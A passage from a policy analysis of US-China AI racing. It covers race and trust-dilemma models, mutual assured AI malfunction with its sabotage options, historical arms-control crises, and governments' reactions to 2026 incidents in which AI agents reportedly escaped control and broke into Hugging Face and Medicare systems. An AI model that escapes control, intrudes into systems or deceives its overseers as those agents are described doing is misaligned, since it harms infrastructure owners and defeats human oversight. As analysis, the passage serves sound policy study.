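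But people did most AI research in that period. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about a time when AI systems do all of it. If that made progress ten times as fast, a country that started six months before its rival would make five years' worth of progress, at the old pace, before its rival began. Nobody knows whether research would speed up that much or soon level off. A government that thinks such a speedup is possible has a reason to race even if every earlier lead disappeared within months.

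### Whether it is an arms race

Scharre objects to calling this competition an arms race. He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires two or more states of roughly comparable strength whose military spending grows abnormally fast because of their rivalry. Growth of 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation is normal, while in an arms race it exceeds 10 percent and may reach 25. By one estimate, the Pentagon budgeted about $5 billion for AI research in 2020, or 0.7 percent of its total. Scharre also points out that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and that private companies pay for most of it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works and found that scholars tend to agree with Scharre about AI as a whole, but accept that the competition could include an arms race in military uses.

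Scharre's figures are old, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them because the definition is so demanding. Military AI spending could have doubled in 2020 without raising the Pentagon's budget by even 1 percent. But a crash program might meet the definition. At $84 billion a year, the scale Belfield called a sprint, it would have raised a $700 billion budget by 12 percent. If China did something similar, the two countries would be in an arms race by Wallace's standard.

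Scharre thinks "security dilemma" describes the situation better than "arms race", but he still worries that a military that believes it is in a race will skip tests to field a system before its rival does. He therefore wants officials to stop claiming that there is an AI arms race.

### A model of cutting corners

Racing means developing AI faster and with less caution because a rival seems close or ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level, drawn at random from a range, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent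 chance of causing a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. Its enmity, also between 0 and 1, measures how much it minds a rival succeeding. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the second team to overtake it. Call the leader's safety *s*, its lead in capability *L* and the enmity *e*. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *L*, which would then be its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s* × (1 − *e*), the leader's chance of success times the value of a rival's success. The second team has no reason to overtake once these are equal:

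*s* − *L* = *s* × (1 − *e*), so *s* = *L* ÷ *e*.

The leader's safety therefore equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

With enmity at 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.6 chooses a safety of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 0.4. If it wrongly believes that it is ahead by only 0.2, it chooses a safety of 0.2, and the chance of disaster doubles to 0.8, although it would have won either way. The original model doesn't include such mistakes, but adding one shows how overestimating a rival could be dangerous even for a country that is comfortably ahead. If enmity were only 0.5, the mistaken leader would choose a safety of 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster would be 0.6. An incident that people blame on a rival could raise the risk in both ways, by making the rival seem closer and more hostile.

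Less intuitively, the race in this model becomes more dangerous when the teams know more about their capabilities. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose complete safety and the chance of disaster is zero. If each knows only its own, the chance is 33 percent. If both know everything, it is about 42 percent. Knowing that a rival is close behind gives the leading team a reason to take more risks.

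This may not count against the inspections that a treaty would need. The teams in the model can't agree to stop, and inspectors wouldn't have to find out how good each country's researchers are to confirm that nobody is training a larger AI model.

The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that one team wins everything, that precautions always slow a team down and that all teams feel the same enmity toward each other. It also describes a single contest, so teams cannot learn from a near miss. Hatz summarizes a later model by Stafford and colleagues (2022), which combines a security dilemma with features of a patent race, such as uncertainty about the outcome. They also find that races between closely matched rivals are especially dangerous. In their model, though, investing in safety can increase the risk, because it encourages a competitor to deploy a less mature system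 sooner.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept the usual premises of the case for racing but argue that they are reasons not to race. One premise, which Aschenbrenner shares, is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments are rational, understand this and care most about their own survival.

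If both premises are true, China has a reason to attack an American project before it is finished, as Futerman also argued against Aschenbrenner. In one war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, the countries that were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but the size of the data centers makes that difficult. China might also hold off because it still expected to win, but then the race would be close and leave no time for caution.

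If a project survived, its builders could still lose control of the system, which would be catastrophic because the system could defeat the armies of great powers. Katzke and Futerman think a decisive advantage would require extremely fast progress, since rivals could otherwise keep up, and that this would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system. Even if the builders kept control, they would gain enough power to threaten democracy at home.

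Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does. They illustrate the trust dilemma with these payoffs:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10 for each | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 for each |

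If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *p*, then holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = *p* + 1. Holding back is better if *p* is more than 1/9, or about 11 percent. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still give each side enough confidence to hold back.

The result depends on how bad a race would be. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the United States would have to be more than 50 percent confident that China had stopped in order to prefer to stop too. If winning alone were worth 12, it would prefer to race even if it were certain that China had stopped. Someone like Aschenbrenner, who thinks people can learn to control superintelligence, might value winning that highly.

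Katzke and Futerman also describe a government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If that government considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it will build the system. The premise that governments are well informed is also doubtful just after a frightening incident. Futerman later warned about a partly informed government that understands the power of superintelligence but fears only China.

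### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues have similar fears but rely on sabotage where Katzke and Futerman rely on trust. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their argument has four premises:

1. A rival's superintelligence would threaten other states' survival, whether or not the rival could control it.
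2. States can find out about a project to build one.
3. They can disable the project before it is finished.
4. Each side knows all this.

A state that tries to dominate the world through AI must expect others to sabotage its project, so it has little to gain from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear attacks in the Cold War. They think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

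Sabotage could begin with hackers or insiders who corrupt a model's training or make its chips fail. If that didn't work, a state could openly attack the data center's cooling or power supply, then bomb the building, then threaten targets unrelated to AI. To prevent misunderstandings, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make clear how they would escalate. They also recommend building large data centers far from cities and using inspections to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service.

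A state would have difficulty knowing when to strike, because companies can hand over their research to AI gradually. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AI that helps researchers from AI that replaces them, but a foreign spy might not notice when a company had moved from the first to the second. The state could therefore strike too early and attack an ordinary business, or wait until it could do nothing.

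A state might also put its data center underground to protect its project. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and that rivals could sabotage the site before it was finished. The delay is a serious obstacle, but the cost may not be, given how much American technology companies already spend on AI. Their argument also does little to rule out a project spread over many ordinary data centers.

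Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which makes secret sabotage easier to hide. For the same reason, a government could mistake an ordinary bug for an attack. And if the victim never suspects sabotage, the sabotage won't deter it from trying again.

The blackout could cause a similar mistake if one of the utilities supplied a large American data center. A data center's power supply is an obvious target for sabotage, so officials might conclude that China was trying to stop an American AI project, even if an escaped AI had caused the blackout. They would probably want to retaliate, and the threat of sabotage, which was supposed to discourage racing, would have brought the two countries closer to war.

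As evidence that states consider preventive attacks, Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. But American leaders chose not to attack either country, and both got the bomb. A future leader might therefore reasonably doubt that anyone would carry out a threat to attack over AI.

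### How racing could make AI safer

The case for racing is stronger than its critics sometimes admit. Aschenbrenner hoped that a long lead would buy time for caution, and the model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports him. In that model, with enmity at 1, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.6 halves the chance of disaster. But the leader has to gain that lead without giving up safety, keep the rival from stealing it, and believe that it is that far ahead.

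The model also gives some support for merging competing companies. Suppose five American companies and one Chinese company have capabilities between 0 and 1, an enmity of 0.5 and full knowledge of one another. The chance of disaster is about 72 percent. Merging the American companies into a single state project leaves two teams and reduces the chance to 42 percent. But if the talk of national survival that justified the merger also raises the enmity to 1, the chance rises to 67 percent. These figures assume that the merged project is no more capable than a single company. If it were further ahead, it could be more cautious. The merged project would also be a more tempting target, because a rival could destroy it in one attack.

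Sarah Kreps gives another reason to hurry in the collection from Perry World House and RAND. She thinks the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI, and that a faster, more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage disagrees in the same collection, arguing that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, and a crash program would probably classify its results.

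### Fewer rules and faster military adoption

A government can also try to speed up AI development by removing rules. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on regulation of AI by individual US states, which supporters said the country needed to avoid losing to China. The ban didn't become law. Abiri describes China as making similar but narrower adjustments, keeping its controls on content while trying not to slow developers down.

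Abiri argues that deregulation makes a country safer only if a short burst of speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow developers down a lot, and the benefits of the lead outweigh the dangers of having fewer safeguards. His evidence is strongest on the first point. On the second, he argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and notes that environmental standards did not destroy the car industry. Cars are a loose comparison, though, and mandatory tests that delayed every new model by months would slow developers down. On the third, he points out that if rivals catch up within months, they soon have the same dangerous capabilities, including help with making bioweapons. He accepts that giving up safeguards might be rational if even a year of superiority were decisive, as people who fear a sudden leap to superintelligence believe it would be.

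Armed forces can also rush testing. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane. Under schedule pressure, the program carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. In April 2000, that condition caused a crash that killed 19 people. The program's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign competitor, so a race with China would add to existing pressure. Scharre also worries that each side will automate more of its forces to keep up with the other's speed. Nobody has the authority to halt a war between great powers the way an exchange can halt a market when automated trading makes prices plunge.

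Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that rushing to adopt commercial AI models weakens the armed forces they are meant to strengthen. Safety engineers traditionally measure how often a system fails at a particular job. Under the strictest standard the paper describes, a safety system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. General tests of a model's abilities don't show that it meets such a standard in a weapon or a command center. Building military systems on commercial models also gives attackers new opportunities, such as tampering with a model or its training data before the military uses it. Most of this evidence concerns known weaknesses rather than failures in combat, and a military that adopts AI too slowly could also be vulnerable. But a military can still adopt AI while testing it carefully, and the tests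 can show which uses are worth the risk.

After the blackout, utilities might want to put AI agents in charge of the surviving power plants to respond to intruders within seconds. If nobody had tested how well the agents could tell an attack from an ordinary surge in demand, they could mistake a surge for an attack and cause another blackout.

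## Crises after which rivals cooperated

The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war in October 1962, and within ten months they had signed their first two agreements to reduce the danger. Governments also reached agreements after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986 and the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985. These cases are the best evidence that a blackout could lead to talks with China instead of a crash program. But in each case, people had proposed much of the agreement before the crisis, so the crisis may only have sped it up.

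### Cuba, the hotline and the test ban

On October 14, 1962, an American spy plane photographed missile sites that the Soviet Union was building in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. On October 28, Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles after Kennedy had publicly offered not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive, so Khrushchev broadcast his last replies on the radio.

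The United States and the Soviet Union had both suggested a faster connection before the Cuban missile crisis. *Hot Line Agreements*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website, dates the American proposal to April 1962 and the Soviet one to July, each as part of a much larger disarmament plan. Six weeks after the crisis, the United States proposed agreeing on the link separately. The two governments signed the hotline agreement, which didn't limit any weapons, on June 20, 1963. Each promised to keep its end working at all times and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. The line carried typed messages, with a radio circuit as a backup. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, the United States used it to prevent misunderstandings about its fleet's movements in the Mediterranean.

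The Partial Test Ban Treaty, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, had a longer history. In 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and public fear of testing grew. The Soviet Union proposed a ban in 1955. From late 1958, the three nuclear powers of the time stopped testing for almost three years while they negotiated. They disagreed mainly about underground tests, because the tremors could look like earthquakes. The United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites, but Khrushchev thought the inspectors would be spies. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) quotes his later admission that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position."

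American negotiators at first wanted 20 inspections a year, enough to check about one in five unexplained tremors on Soviet territory. They later thought eight to ten would be enough, and Kennedy was willing to consider five. The Soviets offered two or three at most. To see why the number mattered, suppose there are 100 unexplained tremors in a year, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. With three inspections, the chance of catching at least one test is

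1 − (95/100 × 94/99 × 93/98) ≈ 0.14.

The chance of catching cheating is about 35 percent with eight inspections and about 68 percent with 20. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, accepted some risk of cheating because he thought unlimited testing was more dangerous.

The dispute over inspections continued after the Cuban crisis. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy in December 1962 that he would accept a few inspections, but the two sides were still arguing about the number the following spring. On July 2, 1963, three weeks after Kennedy had called for better relations in a speech, Khrushchev accepted a ban that left out underground tests. Other countries could detect explosions in the air without sending inspectors. According to *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003), negotiators then needed only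 ten days in Moscow. On August 5, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty against tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater.

The United States had proposed some version of this limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, so the crisis probably sped up an agreement that was already available. Both leaders had another motive, which was to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. Kennedy was especially worried about China, and Khrushchev about West Germany.

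The treaty reduced fallout but didn't end the arms race. To win over his military chiefs, Kennedy promised an aggressive program of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. Underground testing continued for three decades. Kimball and Boese argue that the treaty weakened public pressure for a complete ban, because it removed the most visible part of the problem. Some underground tests later leaked radioactive gas across borders, and the two governments avoided criticizing each other in public, according to the National Security Archive (2013).

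### Chernobyl and the duty to warn

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on April 26, 1986, and the Soviet government told other countries nothing for nearly three days. By then, workers at a Swedish power station had set off radiation alarms. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, didn't speak publicly about the accident until May 14, when he accused the West of "a mountain of lies," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Says the ‘Worst Is Over,’ Blasts West ‘Lies’*. In the same speech, he proposed an international system for prompt warning of nuclear accidents. In a 1986 statement in the Reagan Library, the White House complained about his "unfounded charges" but said his proposals deserved "the most serious consideration."

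Governments then moved quickly. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) told the United Nations that experts had agreed on the texts of two conventions in a four-week meeting that summer. The agency's members adopted both on September 26, five months after the accident, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed immediately.

The first convention requires a country to notify the IAEA and any affected neighbors "forthwith" if a nuclear accident is likely to spread significant radiation across its borders. The second convention sets out how a country can ask for help, protects foreign helpers from arrest and lawsuits, and requires the country to return borrowed equipment. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) describes several gaps. The duty to notify doesn't cover nuclear weapons, though the five nuclear powers promised to report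 weapons accidents likely to affect a neighbor. A government also doesn't have to report an accident whose effects stay inside its borders, and it can require others to keep the information it shares confidential.

The head of the Soviet delegation said the delay in April happened because officials didn't understand how large the accident was or that fallout would leave the country. If so, the convention might not have produced a much earlier warning.

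Chernobyl did more to bring about an agreement than the Cuban crisis did. In 1984, the IAEA had published voluntary accident-reporting guidelines that the Soviet Union had helped write. The accident persuaded governments to turn these into binding conventions, which went much faster because a text already existed. But the conventions did not slow the nuclear industry. Delegates hoped the conventions would restore public confidence in nuclear power, and the IAEA's head said there was "no mood" to dismantle it.

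### The ozone hole

In 1974, two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. In March 1985, governments meeting in Vienna signed a convention that promised research but no cuts in CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 percent since the 1960s. Formal negotiations on controls began in December 1986, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987, 28 months after the British report.

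Accounts differ on how much the ozone hole influenced the Montreal Protocol. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* describes its discovery as a spur to the protocol. But Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, recalls in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that during the talks most scientists considered the hole an anomaly, because their models hadn't predicted it and it might have had natural causes. He dates conclusive evidence against CFCs to March 1988, six months after the protocol. The negotiators officially ignored the hole, but delegates saw NASA's vivid satellite maps of it, and one compared them to testimony that a judge tells a jury to disregard. The hole probably added urgency to negotiations that the Vienna meeting had already made likely.

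The Montreal Protocol froze CFC use at 1986 levels and then required a total cut of 50 percent in two stages. Some members of President Reagan's cabinet objected to the second stage. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) describes a study in which Reagan's economic advisers estimated that the freeze and the first cut of 20 percent would prevent about 990,000 American deaths and bring benefits worth 100 times their cost. Reagan sided with the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency.

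Producers could also look to substitutes for CFCs. According to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005), DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the 1970s and came out in favor of international limits in 1986. Many people suspected that it wanted to create a market for its new chemicals. Falkner thinks the 1987 agreement solved only some of the problem, partly because it left out some substitutes that also damaged ozone. Governments later replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phaseout and expanded the list of controlled chemicals from eight to more than 90.

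The Montreal Protocol is a weaker example of cooperation between rivals than the other two cases because nobody thought CFCs would decide the balance of military power. The dispute also did not follow Cold War lines. The Soviet Union opposed strict controls, but so did Japan, and Benedick names the European Community as the main opponent.

### Six conditions, and a pandemic

Six conditions may help explain these agreements. The entries in the table are judgments that compare these cases with COVID-19, a shared danger that led to a quarrel.

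| Condition | Test ban, 1963 | Nuclear accidents, 1986 | Ozone, 1987 | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A harm both sides could suffer | Fallout and nuclear war | Fallout | Skin cancer | Disease |
| Agreement on the cause | Yes | Yes, within weeks | Partial until 1988 | No |
| A proposal already drafted | Limited ban proposed in 1959 | Guidelines from 1984 | Vienna Convention, without controls | Reporting rules from 2005 |
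| Means of verification | Yes, except underground | Detectors in other countries | Few producers to monitor | China controlled access to evidence |
| Affordable alternatives | Underground tests | Reporting cost little | Substitutes in development | Lockdowns were expensive |
| Leaders able to make concessions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardly |

In 2020, governments already had a treaty for reporting outbreaks. The International Health Regulations, which they had revised after the SARS epidemic, required a country to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of identifying a possible international health emergency. Yet police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor who had warned his colleagues about the disease later named COVID-19. In March, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the American army might have brought the virus to Wuhan, and President Trump began calling it the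 "Chinese virus." The UN Security Council did not call for a ceasefire in the world's wars during the pandemic until July, because the United States and China disagreed about whether to mention the WHO. Also in July, Trump gave notice that the United States would leave the WHO.

Countries still cooperated to some extent on Covid-19. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and vaccine makers abroad began work within days. WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but by then Trump had announced for a second time that the United States was leaving the WHO.

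The Chernobyl accident in 1986 also led to secrecy and accusations at first, so they can't explain the different outcome by themselves. One difference is that Soviet experts gave foreign specialists a detailed account of the accident that August. When an international team visited Wuhan in early 2021, China didn't give it the raw data it wanted on early patients. Another is that Gorbachev was trying to improve relations with the West, whereas in 2020 relations between China and the United States were getting worse and Trump was running for reelection. Any of these differences could have mattered.

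### How AI compares

AI meets some of these conditions. An escaped AI agent could cross borders as fallout did, and both governments would have reason to stop it. A blackout confined to one country is different, because the other might even welcome it. Whether a race to superintelligence seems harmful to both countries depends on how likely people think its builders are to lose control of it, and experts disagree about that. Complete agreement may not be necessary, since governments accepted the Montreal Protocol while the science was unsettled. But the scientists advising those governments had worked on a joint assessment, whereas each country's AI experts may know much less about the other's most advanced systems.

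The 1984 guidelines suggest that governments should draft rules for reporting AI incidents before they need them. They can build on work such as Ortega's proposed 24-hour deadline and the new US-China incident channel. Private groups have also drafted treaties to limit the development of superintelligence, but neither the US nor China has adopted one.

**Verification** is the hardest condition to meet. A country will at least notice if a foreign AI agent attacks its hospitals, though it may not know who is responsible. Training is harder to detect. Satellites can find the largest data centers but can't easily show whether one is training a more powerful model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need access to the computers or their records, and Khrushchev's objection would apply even more strongly because a spy among them might be able to steal the model itself. A project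 spread over many ordinary data centers might also give inspectors no sign of where to look, as a suspicious tremor could for a nuclear test.

The two countries could follow the example of the 1963 test ban and limit only what they can check, such as new data centers above a certain size. Developers might then move their work to places that are harder to see, as the nuclear powers moved their tests underground. An underground test usually did far less harm to other countries than one in the atmosphere. But a superintelligence that escaped from a hidden project could do as much harm as one from a known project, and other countries would have less warning.

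Some dangerous practices have affordable alternatives, such as testing agents on networks with no internet connection. But a government that expects superintelligence to decide the balance of power has no substitute for it. Some companies might support limits for commercial reasons, as DuPont did, if their models already had better safeguards than their competitors'. LeCun already suspects Anthropic of similar motives. Such suspicions are a reason to examine the rules a company proposes, but DuPont's change of position helped the ozone layer whatever the company's motives.

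Leaders may also be unable to make concessions. Kennedy made his compromise in the Cuban missile crisis easier to accept at home by hiding his promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. A president who had publicly blamed China for the blackout would find it hard to sign an agreement with China a few months later, especially one that let Chinese inspectors into American data centers.

### The crises that led nowhere

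People remember these three cases because they ended in agreements. Suppose rivals had gone through 40 frightening crises and cooperated after only four of them. A reader who knew only those four would think crises usually lead to cooperation.

Two earlier crises had set back the test-ban talks. In the spring of 1960, negotiators had narrowed their differences, and a summit in Paris that May might have produced an agreement. Then the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and relations became too hostile for a deal. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the United States followed two weeks later. The same governments were negotiating about the same subject each time, but only the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 made an agreement more likely.

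The six conditions, like the five features drawn from GTG-1002, are weak evidence because they come from cases whose outcomes are already known. COVID-19 differs from the successes in several ways at once, so it is impossible to tell which condition mattered most. A better test would cover all serious crises between rivals, including the forgotten ones.

### National-security officials as negotiators

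The test ban suggests that governments can cooperate on a danger while still treating it as a matter of national security. Kennedy said the Moscow talks carried "the hopes of all mankind," but he also defended the treaty as "safer by far for the United States than an unlimited nuclear arms race." McNamara made a similar argument inside the government. The military chiefs reluctantly supported the treaty, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The Senate would probably have rejected it if the chiefs had testified against it.

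Lewis-Jones argues more generally that efforts to protect humanity from nuclear war will succeed only if states see them as part of their own national security. This complicates both Futerman's claim that the two framings lead to conflicting measures and Sears's view that national securitization was to blame for the failure of the Baruch Plan. After a blackout, people could accept that the nation's survival was at stake and support an agreement with China as the best way to protect it. Intelligence agencies would probably have to take part anyway, since they would be best placed to detect cheating.

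But military leaders can demand concessions in return for their support. The military chiefs' conditions helped turn the test ban into an agreement that restricted where countries tested but let testing continue. Their counterparts today might accept limits on AI only if a secret military program could continue. Military support isn't always essential, though. The most important supporters of the 1987 Montreal Protocol in Washington were diplomats, environmental officials and economists.

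Two rivals may also cooperate because they fear someone else. Kennedy hoped the test ban would put pressure on China to give up its bomb program and told his negotiator to find out whether the Soviet Union might consider joint action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. A US-China agreement on AI could likewise focus on keeping powerful models away from terrorists and smaller countries, while leaving both countries free to race each other. Other countries would have less reason to accept those limits. China refused to sign the test ban and exploded its first atomic bomb in October 1964.

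## How governments responded to the AI incidents of 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. By mid-October, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed several more control failures, including an intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal. The United States and China were already rivals in AI, so their responses are the best available test of whether an AI incident can speed up an arms race.

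A government can treat such incidents as a hazard that both countries face and could manage together, as a domestic matter to settle by regulating its own companies, or as a national threat, either from a rival or from falling behind one. If the claim is right, governments would increasingly describe incidents as national threats and then develop AI faster.

### The first American reactions

Six days after the disclosure, CNAS called the Hugging Face intrusion a warning shot and a failure to control AI. The think tank asked for mandatory reporting, more research on keeping models under control, government oversight of models that companies use only internally, and an annual budget of $59 million to $100 million for CAISI. It also wanted officials to assure companies that working together on safety would not break antitrust law. Its article doesn't mention China, although CNAS specializes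 in national security and had published a report six weeks earlier calling Chinese AI a serious and growing threat.

Some of the domestic response began before the intrusion became public. On June 25, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to require reports of serious AI incidents. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that the agency had started before OpenAI's disclosure, so the disclosure can't have prompted the investigation.

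### The argument over pacing the frontier

Some of the most prominent calls for caution came from inside the industry. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the prospect of AI systems that improve themselves. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry and eventually cooperating with other countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself.

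According to Mint (2026), Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger" for the world and that the United States should keep its limits on chip exports. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Reuters report that Amodei wanted democracies to slow down only as far as they could without losing their lead.

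How long such a slowdown could last depends on the size of the lead. Suppose American companies are seven months ahead and halve their pace, while Chinese companies keep theirs. China then gains half a month every month, and the lead lasts

7 ÷ 0.5 = 14 months.

It would last longer if Chinese companies rely on distilling American models, because they would then slow down too.

Trump rejected the idea the next day. He called critics of AI "very negative forces" and said that whoever wins the AI race "wins," though he also promised guardrails. On September 14, he posted that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers and that only China was happy about it. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said Congress wouldn't lead in regulating AI safety. He accepted the need for some safety measures but warned that losing the American edge to China would be a "national security threat."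 People who took the risks seriously also discussed them in terms of competition with China, as in the Brookings podcast episode *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026).

Neither Trump nor Johnson blamed China for the incidents in these remarks. They used China as a reason not to slow down.

On November 22, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, warned in an essay against a "handover" of society to AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

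### The response in Beijing

At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi Jinping said that AI should always remain under human control and that countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Mint interprets the second remark as a criticism of American chip controls. Xi presented AI as a shared hazard and, on Mint's reading, accused the United States of treating it as a national threat.

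Chinese regulators already took loss of control seriously before the incidents of 2026. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* traces the concern to the government's first AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2024, which said that a future AI might copy itself and compete with humans for power. The 2025 edition added that AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence. In May 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion, regulators told developers of AI agents to get better at detecting and stopping improper behavior. The next edition of the framework, published on September 14, noted that AI was increasingly capable of deception. Regulators update the framework every year, so they would probably have published a new edition even without the incidents.

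The strongest Chinese statement of a national threat came on September 13 from Chen Yixin, head of the Ministry of State Security, which runs much of China's intelligence work. He wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. He also listed risks to Communist Party rule and the military. This is closer to a claim about survival than anything Johnson said, but Chen seems to have worried mainly about what foreign adversaries could do with AI, not about American models escaping.

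The next day, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to Amodei's essay by criticizing "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition." Mint reports that the ministry saw the American calls to slow down as part of a Cold War strategy for holding back a rival. Xin Qiang, an American-studies scholar at Fudan University, told Global Times that AI governance should not lock in existing technological advantages. This suspicion has some basis, since Amodei had said openly that he wanted to preserve the American lead. The objection would be weaker against a proposal that limited both countries equally.

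Chinese AI researchers had another reason to be less alarmed. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggested that people at American companies may see more dangerous behavior because their models are more advanced. Some Chinese engineers saw an existential threat from AI as a distant concern.

When the American company Anthropic introduced Mythos, which finds security flaws automatically, the Chinese government was alarmed and pushed Chinese companies to match it. Its reaction resembles the American reaction to Sputnik, since officials were responding to what a rival's technology could do rather than to an accident. One of the companies, Z.AI, said in August that it had matched Mythos, but this claim needs independent testing. Z.AI's co-founder Tang Jie had told employees in July that the company would spend two years working toward AI that improves itself, while also putting billions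 of dollars into safety.

### The incident channel and the November exchange

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during economic talks before Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). On September 25, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue." ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) reports that they also planned another high-level exchange on AI's risks and benefits by November. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

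Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, including today's systems, and on September 29 he ordered federal agencies to do the same. That day he said he didn't want to work with Xi on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. His government had announced the dialogue only four days earlier.

In a November speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China had begun their AI dialogue and expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. But he said they were still establishing the incident channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He said the two sides would take the dialogue further in Shenzhen, where Trump was about to meet Xi again.

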